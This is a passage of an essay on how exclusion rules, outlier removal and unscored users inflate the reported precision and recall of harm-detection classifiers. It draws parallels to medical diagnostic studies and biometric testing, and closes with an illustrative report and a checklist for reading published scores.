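Simmons and colleagues then simulated studies in which no real effect existed. If the analysis had been fixed in advance, 5% of them would have shown an effect. Allowing the researcher one choice after seeing the results, such as whether to drop one of three experimental conditions, raised this false-positive rate to between 7.7% and 12.6%, depending on the choice. Allowing four such choices raised it to 60.7%. None of the four was about outliers. They mention excluding participants as one of the choices they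 left out, and think their estimates may be too low for that reason.

In *Big little lies*, Stefan and Schönbrodt (2023) simulated researchers who tried 12 methods of finding outliers in search of a significant result, which raised the false-positive rate to almost 30%. They also cite an earlier simulation in which choosing among cut-offs of 2, 2.5 and 3 standard deviations produced false-positive rates of up to 45%. The rates were highest for skewed data, and online activity is usually skewed. Excluding data after checking how this changes the results seems to be common, since 38.2% of researchers in one survey and 24% of criminologists in another admitted to it.

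A single exclusion rule can also produce misleading results if it depends on the hypothesis being tested. *Outlier Exclusion Procedures Must be Blind to the Researcher's Hypothesis* (André, 2021) reports that looking for outliers separately within each experimental group led to false-positive rates as high as 43%.

The equivalent in a classifier test is to look for outliers separately among harmful and harmless users. That can help in training, but in a test it may remove the users the classifier gets wrong. Suppose 9,900 harmless users have risk scores that follow a bell curve, and the classifier flags anyone more than two standard deviations above their average. It will wrongly flag about 225 of them, so if it also catches 80 harmful users, its precision is 0.26. If a team removes harmless users whose scores are more than two standard deviations from that average, it will remove all 225,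 and precision will rise to 1. Outlier rules normally use a user's features instead of the classifier's score, so the real effect would be weaker, but the classifier often wrongly flags harmless people with unusual features.

André recommends rules that are blind to the hypothesis. Karch (2024), in *Outliers May Not Be Automatically Removed*, replies that this isn't enough. In one of Karch's simulations, the treated group had a higher true average than the control group. Removing everyone more than two standard deviations from the overall average took mostly high scores from the treated group and low scores from the control group, so the estimated difference was 18% too small. In other simulations, the groups had the same true average, but one group's scores varied more. The false-positive rate was 5% to 7% without outlier removal and reached 100% with it in the worst cases. Karch concludes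 that researchers may not remove a data point solely because it is an outlier.

*Comparison of Different Response Time Outlier Exclusion Methods* also found that the choice of rule alone affects the false-positive rate. Three rules, including a version of the interquartile rule, had rates of 10% to about 25%.

Some researchers disagree about using separate exclusion rules for separate groups. *The Appropriateness of Outlier Exclusion Approaches Depends on the Expected Contamination*, a commentary on André, defends separate rules where a common cut-off would make selection bias worse, and argues that the right rule depends on how the bad data arise. This seems correct. If one version of an app doubles the recorded message counts, a limit for that version alone makes sense. But the argument doesn't justify separate rules for harmful and harmless users in a test, because those users are grouped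 by label rather than by something like app version.

The simulations don't show how much damage outlier rules have done in published research. *Outlier Removal and the Relation with Reporting Errors and Quality of Psychological Research* (Bakker and Wicherts, 2014) found that the evidence was no weaker in articles that reported removing outliers than in articles that didn't. But in 41% of the articles that reported no removal, the sample size didn't match the statistics, so many of those researchers may have removed data without mentioning it. *Questionable research practices may have little effect on replicability* points out that trying several cut-offs also makes researchers more likely to detect a real effect. A team building a classifier can try its exclusion rules on validation data and keep every test user, which gives it that benefit without inflating the reported accuracy.

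A team that chose its exclusion rule after seeing the test results can at least follow the advice of Simmons and colleagues and publish the results with the removed people included.

### How classifier scores differ from significance tests

The false-positive rates above don't measure errors in precision or recall. A significance test has only two outcomes, so each extra exclusion rule a researcher tries is another chance to get a significant result. A larger sample offers little protection, because sample size made almost no difference in Stefan and Schönbrodt's simulations once the researcher tried all 12 methods.

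Precision and recall have no such threshold. If a team tries several rules and reports the highest score, chance makes that score somewhat too high, though less so in a large test. Suppose true recall is 0.70, and the team reports the best of five independent estimates, each based on 100 harmful users. The reported recall will be about 0.75 on average. With 10,000 harmful users per estimate, it will be about 0.705. The inflation is smaller than this when exclusion rules are applied to the same test set, because they keep many of the same people and their scores are therefore correlated.

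In *Which Leakage Types Matter?*, Roth (2026) used 2,047 datasets to measure how much various mistakes raise the area under the ROC curve. Choosing the best of ten model configurations by their test scores added 0.040 on average compared with choosing one at random. Some of that gain was real, because some configurations were better than others. Running the same configuration from ten random starting points and reporting the best result measures luck more directly. This added 0.137 in datasets of 50 rows and only 0.005 in datasets of 10,000 rows, although the larger size was tested on fewer datasets. Fitting an outlier detector to all the data, instead of only the training data, made no measurable difference.

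In *Not All Data Leakage Is Equal*, Sharma (2026) found that preparing the data with the help of test labels added about 0.02 to the area under the curve in eight datasets, while rescaling the data or filling in missing values without labels added almost nothing. A team that has to set a cut-off using all its users therefore takes only a small risk, provided it ignores their labels.

But neither Roth nor Sharma tested what happens when a rule removes people from the test. That effect is systematic, so more data won't reduce it. If a rule removes the users whom a classifier handles worst, the score will overstate accuracy for the whole population, even if the rule was fixed in advance and the test has a million users. Karch found the same pattern in group comparisons, where the error caused by removing outliers stayed the same size as samples grew, while the confidence intervals narrowed around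 the wrong value.

### Matching the claim to the users

A test that excludes users with fewer than ten messages can show that a classifier catches 80% of groomers who have sent at least ten messages, but not that it catches 80% of all groomers.

A claim about some users is useful only if readers can tell which users it covers. Anyone can count a user's messages, but the outlier rule in the earlier study of game players depended on ratings that nobody has for a new player, so readers can't tell whether the study's results apply to that player.

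Classifiers need to be compared on the same users. *Designing, conducting, and reporting reproducible animal experiments* gives an example from stroke research of how losing subjects can distort a comparison. If a treatment kills the animals with the most brain damage, the survivors will have less damage, and the treatment may appear to work. Similarly, if one classifier gives no score for users who are hard to classify, and the team leaves unscored users out of the test, that classifier may look better than one that scores everyone.

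### Six common exclusions

The table applies these reasons to six kinds of account, assuming the team fixed its exclusion rule in advance and words its claim correctly.

| Accounts | In the target population? | Will the platform exclude them too? | Is the record wrong? | Leave them out of the test? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The platform's own test accounts | No | Yes, using a staff list | No | Yes |
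| Accounts with logging errors | Yes | Only if it can detect the fault | Yes | No, if the team can repair the record |
| Automated accounts | Yes, if the classifier will score them | Only if a bot filter runs first | No | Only those the same filter removes |
| Users under a minimum number of posts | Yes | Only if it uses the same minimum | No | Only if it uses the same minimum |
| Statistical outliers | Yes | Rarely | Unknown until someone checks | No, unless the check finds an error |
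| Users with disputed labels | Yes | No, because it can't identify them in advance | The label may be | No |

The table doesn't include saving computing time, which was part of the reason for the six-message filter on the PAN chats. A team that can't process everyone can test a random sample instead.

Users with disputed labels are the hardest exclusions to judge. If two moderators disagree about whether a user is a groomer, that user is probably hard for the classifier to label too, so excluding them will tend to raise the score. The team can instead calculate the score twice, once counting disputed users as harmful and once as harmless.

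Asking for a second opinion only when the classifier and the label disagree biases the evaluation in the classifier's favor. Suppose a classifier makes 100 correct flags and 50 wrong ones, for a precision of 0.67, and a second moderator would reverse a fifth of the labels in each group. If the moderator reviews only the wrong flags, ten become correct and precision rises to 0.73. If the moderator reviews all the flags, 20 of the correct ones also become wrong, and precision falls to 0.60.

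### The case for excluding more people

Some records hold too little for anyone to judge. If a groomer has joined a platform and written nothing, it is unfair to count this as the classifier's mistake. But the groomer has still gone undetected, as with the predators filtered out of the PAN chats, and someone deciding whether children are safe on the platform needs to know how often this happens.

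The team should also check whether the records contain too little information to classify users. It can show moderators the same five messages per user that the classifier gets and measure how well the moderators separate harmful users from harmless ones. If they do well, raising the minimum number of messages would only hide a weakness in the classifier.

A second argument is that noisy cases can hide real differences between methods. Suppose classifier A is right about 85% of users with long histories and classifier B about 80%. Users with short histories make up half of the population, and both classifiers are right about only 50% of them, which is no better than guessing. Across all users, the difference shrinks from 5 percentage points to 2.5. If the team tests each classifier on a separate sample, it needs about 900 users per classifier for an 80% chance of detecting the larger difference,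 and about 5,600 for the smaller one.

This is a good reason to compare methods on users with long histories, provided the team claims only that A is better for those users. The result may differ for other users. In the bot study described earlier, the behavior classifier's lead over the content classifier was 0.175 among the least active quarter of accounts and 0.087 in the third quarter. A minimum that removed the least active accounts would have hidden the largest difference between the two methods.

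Health-record researchers have a more serious argument, that a thin record can be misleading. Williams (2021), in *Constructing Epidemiologic Cohorts from Electronic Health Record Data*, explains that records list the diseases doctors found but rarely those they looked for and ruled out. If a patient has seen a doctor once and the record doesn't mention depression, perhaps nobody asked. Williams calls this a "weak no" and argues that researchers should leave out patients whose records fall below a minimum standard of completeness.

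When Williams ignored everything recorded more than two years before the start of a study of 79,354 diabetes patients, the median number of contacts with the health system fell from 22 to 4 per patient. The share of patients with a recorded history of depression fell from 25% to 21%, and the share with a recorded history of chest pain fell from 22% to 15%. These were the same patients, so the shorter records left out real illnesses.

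Platforms also have unreliable negative labels, because they often count users as harmless when nobody has investigated them. But a platform can investigate and label a random sample of those users, as described earlier, whereas medical researchers who work with old records can't go back and examine the patients.

Williams also concedes that completeness is hard to define objectively, that the criteria are largely untestable, and that they select too many sick people. The diabetes patients came from a group of about 500,000 people who had received primary care for at least two years, only a third of everyone in the database. This restriction is acceptable for a model that doctors will use on similar patients, but the model's accuracy for the other two thirds is unknown.

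Hripcsak, Knirsch and colleagues (2011), in *Bias Associated with Mining Electronic Health Records*, provide the best example of an exclusion that improved results. They used hospital records to repeat a 1997 study of pneumonia death rates, which had divided patients into five classes by severity. In their first attempt, which included 18,715 cases, the supposedly healthiest patients died at almost twice the rate of the next class. Many of the patients turned out not to have pneumonia. Others were so ill on arrival that they died in the emergency department before anyone recorded their symptoms, so their records made them look healthy.

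Hripcsak and colleagues then required a formal diagnosis of pneumonia and, for patients admitted to the hospital, a discharge summary. This left 1,935 cases, and the death rates no longer differed significantly from those in the 1997 study. The smaller sample made a significant difference harder to detect, since its margins of error would be roughly three times as wide, but the worst anomaly had also mostly disappeared.

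Removing people without pneumonia was correct because they were never in the target population. Requiring a discharge summary is harder to justify. It excluded people who died on arrival, who belonged to that population and lacked a summary because they were so ill. Hripcsak and colleagues suspect that this filter removed some of the most severe cases, since the death rate in the sickest class was slightly below the 1997 figure. They add that without the older study, it would have been hard to tell whether the new results were trustworthy.

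On platforms, users whom moderators ban after one or two messages are a similar group, and requiring a minimum number of messages would remove them from the test. Hripcsak and colleagues found their problems by reading individual cases, and they recommend starting with the most and least severe.

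## Reporting results with the excluded users counted

Adding one row to the usual table of results is enough to show what an exclusion does. For the platform that scores only users with at least ten messages, the table looks like this:

| | Harmful users | Harmless users | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 280 | 120 | 400 |
| Scored but not flagged | 70 | 5,530 | 5,600 |
| Not scored | 150 | 3,850 | 4,000 |
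| Total | 500 | 9,500 | 10,000 |

Readers can use the third row to calculate precision and recall for any default decision. They add it to the second row if the platform treats unscored users as safe, or to the first row if the platform treats them as harmful. If the team has no labels for the unscored users, it can still report the total of 4,000 and the bounds described earlier.

### Unreadable heart scans

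Medical researchers sometimes use tables like this for tests that don't always give a result. For example, some CT scans for narrowed heart arteries are unreadable, especially where calcium has built up in the vessels. Pavlou, Kurtz and Song (2021), in *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology*, advise researchers to report patients with unclear results in a separate row rather than excluding them.

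In the dissertation *Die Sechsfeldertafel in Kombination mit einer Intention-to-Diagnose Herangehensweise* (2013), based on a 2012 paper with two colleagues, Schütz measured how much patients with unreadable scans change the results. Schütz found 120 studies that compared CT with conventional angiography, an invasive examination whose result was treated as correct. In 26 of them, with 2,298 patients, the published numbers were detailed enough to calculate accuracy with and without the unreadable scans.

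Schütz counted every unreadable scan as an error, an approach called "intention to diagnose". Sensitivity, the medical term for recall, fell from 98.2% to 92.7%, so the share of missed cases rose from 1.8% to 7.3%. Schütz's other results imply that specificity, the share of people without the disease whom a test correctly clears, fell from about 89% to 79%.

Ma, Suri and Chu (2014), in *A trivariate meta-analysis of diagnostic studies accounting for prevalence and non-evaluable subjects*, analyzed the same 26 studies with a slightly different statistical model. They compared four ways of counting the unreadable scans:

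| Unreadable scans | Sensitivity | Specificity | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left out | 98.0% | 87.4% | 88.4% |
| All counted as positive | 98.1% | 75.9% | 78.9% |
| All counted as negative | 91.7% | 89.0% | 88.4% |
| All counted as errors | 91.7% | 76.2% | 78.0% |

The last row could not occur in practice, because a hospital would have to treat unreadable scans as positive for healthy patients and negative for sick ones. The second row applies if doctors send everyone with an unreadable scan for conventional angiography. The scan then misses hardly any more cases, but about 24% of patients without narrowed arteries have an unnecessary invasive examination, compared with 13% if unreadable scans are left out.

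Ma and colleagues defend leaving unreadable scans out when estimating sensitivity and specificity. If the chance of an unreadable scan depends on whether the patient has the disease, but not on what a readable scan would have shown, the estimates from the remaining patients are correct. In one of their simulations, a tenth of the results were missing at random. Leaving them out gave nearly correct estimates, while counting them as errors made sensitivity and specificity about 12% too low. Precision could still be wrong if results were missing at different rates for sick and healthy people.

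This is a good way to estimate how accurate the scan would be if every image were readable, but a doctor with an unreadable image needs to know what happens to that patient. The assumption is also doubtful if calcium made the image unreadable, because arteries with slightly less calcium may be readable but still hard to judge. On a platform, the equivalent assumption is that the classifier would catch harmful users with three messages as often as it catches other harmful users if they wrote more, but even if that is true, these users have written only three.

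The effect can be much larger when many results are unreadable. In *Diagnostic Accuracy of Coronary CT Angiography*, a 2025 study of candidates for heart-valve replacement, 78 of 285 vessels were unreadable. Including them cut precision from 56% to 27% and accuracy from 87% to 66%. The share of negative results that were correct stayed at 95%, which suggests the researchers counted every unreadable vessel as positive. If so, only about eight of the 78 were diseased.

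Sometimes an exclusion makes little difference. *Non-invasive estimation of coronary resistance and compliance* (2026), a test of a heart device, gives results for all 100 patients and for the 94 who remained after an exclusion. The exclusion raised sensitivity from 81.4% to 81.6% and specificity from 87.7% to 89.3%. Readers can judge the effect for themselves because the study reports both sets of results.

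Biopsies with too little tissue are probably the closest medical parallel to users with too little data. *Diagnostic accuracy of percutaneous transthoracic needle biopsy among peripheral pulmonary lesions* (2024) counts them as errors, as Schütz did with unreadable scans. Readers still need the number of unusable results, because a combined score doesn't separate wrong results from unusable ones. In *The effectiveness of coronary computed tomography angiography and functional testing* (2024), older scanners produced most of the unreadable scans, so a hospital with newer scanners could expect fewer.

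### People who can't enroll

Researchers who test biometric systems, such as fingerprint readers, report two kinds of failure separately. The failure-to-enroll rate is the share of people from whom the system can't record a usable print in the first place. The false reject rate is the share of enrolled people whom the system then fails to recognize. The two combine as follows:

total failure rate = failure-to-enroll rate + (1 − failure-to-enroll rate) × false reject rate

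If 5% of people can't enroll and the system wrongly rejects 2% of the rest, it fails for 6.9% of people in total (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.02). The 2% is multiplied by 0.95 because the system can only reject people who have enrolled. Testers call this total the generalized false reject rate.

Both parts are necessary because a manufacturer can lower the false reject rate by refusing to enroll people with faint fingerprints. Suppose a competing system fails to enroll only 1% of people but wrongly rejects 4% of the rest. Its false reject rate is twice as high, yet it fails only 5.0% of people in total.

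The same formula gives the share of harmful users a platform misses. If 30% of them are unscored and treated as safe, and the classifier misses 20% of the rest, the platform misses 0.30 + 0.70 × 0.20, or 44%. This matches the recall of 0.56 calculated earlier.

### A model report

Here is a compact report for the same platform. All the figures are invented.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Select accounts for review by a moderator |
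| Target population | All accounts open on March 1, except the company's own |
| Data | Each account's messages up to March 1 |
| Labels | Moderators' investigations, including reports from the next six months |
| Exclusion rule | Fewer than ten messages; chosen before the test, and the same in actual use |
| Default decision | Treat as safe until the tenth message |
| Coverage | 60% of all users, 70% of harmful users |
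| Precision | 0.70 (95% confidence interval 0.66 to 0.74) |
| Recall on scored users | 0.80 (0.76 to 0.84) |
| Recall over everyone | 0.56 (0.52 to 0.60) |

The report should also include a flow chart of the users lost at each step. *Graphical presentation of diagnostic information* describes charts that show how many patients were eligible, how many entered the study, how many had the disease and how many tested positive or negative. A table can give the same information:

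| Step | Users removed | Users left | Harmful users left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draw a random sample of accounts | | 10,300 | Unknown |
| Remove the company's own test accounts | 200 | 10,100 | Unknown |
| Set aside accounts on which moderators disagreed | 100 | 10,000 | 500 |
| Remove accounts with fewer than ten messages | 4,000 | 6,000 | 350 |

The classifier flagged 400 of the remaining 6,000 users, 280 of them correctly.

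The report should also give the results with the 100 disputed accounts counted as harmful and again with them counted as harmless. Suppose the platform would have flagged 20 of them under its rules. If all 100 are harmful, recall over everyone is 300/600, or 0.50, and precision is 300/420, or 0.71. If all are harmless, recall stays at 0.56 and precision falls to 0.67. How the disputed accounts are labeled therefore affects the results much less than the ten-message minimum does.

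The next table shows results at three thresholds. The platform uses 0.7.

| Threshold | Correct flags | All flags | Precision | Recall on scored users | Recall over everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 315 | 700 | 0.45 | 0.90 | 0.63 |
| 0.7 | 280 | 400 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.56 |
| 0.9 | 210 | 240 | 0.88 | 0.60 | 0.42 |

Lowering the threshold from 0.7 to 0.5 finds 35 more harmful users but also produces 265 more wrong flags. Recall over everyone is at most 0.70 at any threshold, as calculated earlier.

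Finally, the report breaks the results down by amount of data and by group, in this case the language people mostly write in:

| Users | Users scored | Harmful users scored | Precision | Recall over everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 10 messages | 0 of 4,000 | 0 of 150 | No flags | 0 of 150 (0) |
| 10 to 29 messages | 2,500 of 2,500 | 130 of 130 | 94 of 154 (0.61) | 94 of 130 (0.72) |
| 30 or more messages | 3,500 of 3,500 | 220 of 220 | 186 of 246 (0.76) | 186 of 220 (0.85) |
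| Mostly English | 5,200 of 8,000 | 300 of 400 | 248 of 340 (0.73) | 248 of 400 (0.62) |
| Mostly other languages | 800 of 2,000 | 50 of 100 | 32 of 60 (0.53) | 32 of 100 (0.32) |

Recall for people who write mostly in other languages is about half that for people who write in English, for two reasons. The minimum removes half of the harmful users who write mostly in other languages, compared with a quarter of those who write in English. The classifier also catches a smaller share of the ones it scores, 64% against 83%. If it caught 83% in both groups, recall for the other-language group would rise from 0.32 to 0.41. If the minimum removed only a quarter of that group's harmful users, and the classifier still caught 64% of those it scored, recall would rise to 0.48. The company would therefore probably gain more from finding a way to score the group's excluded users than from improving the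 classifier on those it already scores.

### What the guidelines require

Three recent guidelines for medical researchers cover parts of such a report. Collins, Moons and colleagues (2024), in *TRIPOD+AI statement*, listed what to report about models that predict a patient's diagnosis or future health. Sounderajah, Guni and colleagues (2025), in *The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence*, did the same for diagnostic tests that use AI, after consulting more than 240 people. PROBAST+AI is a tool for judging whether a prediction model's development or evaluation was biased.

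The *TRIPOD+AI Checklist* has items on the target population, the data sources and how representative the data are. *The STARD-AI (Standards for Reporting of Diagnostic accuracy-Artificial Intelligence) checklist* is more specific about exclusions. Researchers should list their inclusion and exclusion criteria for both people and data, in the order they applied them. They should provide a flow diagram, explain how they handled missing and indeterminate results, and include a table comparing the test's results with the right answers. They should also report whether the distribution of the disease in their data matches its distribution among the people the test is intended for.

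Another item is whether the patients were a consecutive series, a random sample or whoever was convenient. Pavlou and colleagues give an example where this may have mattered. In a study of consecutive patients, emergency doctors using ultrasound found 70% of blood clots in the leg. Other studies, which had not taken patients consecutively, reported finding 100%, possibly because they left out complex cases or ambiguous results.

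STARD-AI requires researchers to explain how they handled indeterminate results, but it does not require a score that includes them. Researchers can therefore comply by stating that they left these results out. That statement is still useful, because readers can look for how many there were and calculate a score that includes them.

Many researchers don't provide even that much. *Has the STARD statement improved the quality of reporting* examined 114 diagnostic studies that one radiology journal published in 2015 and 2019, after an earlier version of STARD had come out. Fewer than 20% reported how indeterminate results were handled, and fewer than 20% included the table comparing test results with the right answers. The newer checklist doesn't guarantee complete reporting either. In one completed copy, the researchers gave a location for their flow diagram but left the line about error analysis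 and fairness blank.

In *Is it possible to detect suicide risk on social media?*, García-Martínez, López-del Hoyo and colleagues (2026) applied PROBAST+AI to 18 studies of classifiers that use psychological features to detect suicide risk, a task close to harm detection. They judged 13 studies to be at high risk of bias and five to be unclear, and found none at low risk. Nine were at high risk because of their participants or data sources, mainly samples that were highly selected or contained an artificially large share of people at risk. The review left out conference papers, where computer scientists publish much of their work, so its figures may not represent the whole field.

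Reviewers often find questionable exclusions. In *A systematic review of machine learning-based prognostic models for acute pancreatitis* (2025), which used the original PROBAST, reviewers considered the choice of whom to include and exclude inappropriate for 26 of 39 models. A high risk-of-bias rating doesn't show how far a score is off, or in which direction.

These guidelines don't bind online platforms, but researchers who test classifiers on platform data can follow them. The EU's Digital Services Act requires all but the smallest companies to publish indicators of the accuracy and possible error rate of their automated moderation. But the Act doesn't specify how to calculate these indicators or how to treat accounts the software never scored, so a company could publish the 0.80 in the model report without the 0.56.

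### A partial disclosure

In *From Manual Search to Artificial Intelligence*, Zhang, Raftery and colleagues (2026) used US health records to study how long people with chronic hives waited for a diagnosis. They disclose more about their exclusions than many researchers do, but some important information is missing. Although they did not test a classifier, someone who did could disclose exclusions in the same way.

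They started with 90,091 diagnosed patients. To focus on new cases, they removed 15,427 who had received treatment in the year before diagnosis, which left 74,664. Another 18,113 had no recorded symptom before diagnosis, so they could calculate a waiting time for only 56,551, or 63% of the original group. The average wait for these patients was 570 days.

Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that leaving out patients with missing information may have biased their results in a direction they can't determine. They suggest that some people without a recorded symptom may have been diagnosed as soon as symptoms appeared. If all 18,113 were, the average wait for all 74,664 patients would be about 432 days. They also warn that the 570 days is an upper estimate because software that searched doctors' notes may have picked up earlier, unrelated symptoms.

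The count of 90,091 already leaves some people out. Patients counted as diagnosed only if they had two diagnosis codes between six and 52 weeks apart, and readers can't tell how many people had only one. Someone whose hives cleared up within a month might be among them. Zhang and colleagues also didn't systematically compare patients who had usable records with those who didn't, though they recommend doing so in future work.

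Some of the counts are inconsistent. For the time from diagnosis to first treatment, the results list 74,664 patients with a usable interval and 22,200 without one, although the study had only 74,664 patients. They also list 3,630 patients with a usable interval for a second treatment and 8,500 for a third, although nobody can have a third treatment without a second. Readers therefore can't be sure how many people these averages describe.

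### Reading someone else's score

Suppose a company announces that its classifier catches 92% of groomers. A reader can check what this means in five steps.

1. Find the raw count. If the classifier caught 46 of 50 groomers, the 95% confidence interval for recall is about 0.81 to 0.97. If it caught 4,600 of 5,000, the interval is less than two percentage points wide. When a paper reports only rates, it is often possible to work out the counts. One classifier reviewed by García-Martínez and colleagues had a recall of 0.52 in a test on 142 Instagram users, 33 of whom had suicidal thoughts. It must therefore have found 17 people, and its true recall could be anywhere from about a third to two thirds.

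2. Trace the losses back to the first list of accounts. Suppose the company drew 20,000 accounts at random and tested only the 6,000 with at least 50 messages. The numbers removed and left should add up at each step. Words like "eligible" or "active" before the first count often mean that someone has already removed people.

3. Look for harmful users among those removed. If moderators identified 130 groomers in the original 20,000 accounts and only 50 remained in the test, the rule removed 80. If the company hasn't looked, ask it to label a random sample of the excluded accounts. It is also worth considering which offenders the rule would remove, such as those who open a new account for each child.

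4. Calculate the recall ceiling. With 50 of 130 groomers in the test, even a perfect classifier could catch only 38% of them. If the platform treats excluded users as safe, this one catches 46 of 130, or 35%. If nobody knows how many groomers were excluded, work out how many it would take to make the classifier unacceptable. For example, 42 would be enough to reduce recall to 50%, which is only 0.3% of the 14,000 excluded accounts.

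5. Decide which claim the number supports. Here the company can say that its classifier catches about 92% of groomers who have sent at least 50 messages, but it can't tell parents that it catches 92% of all groomers.
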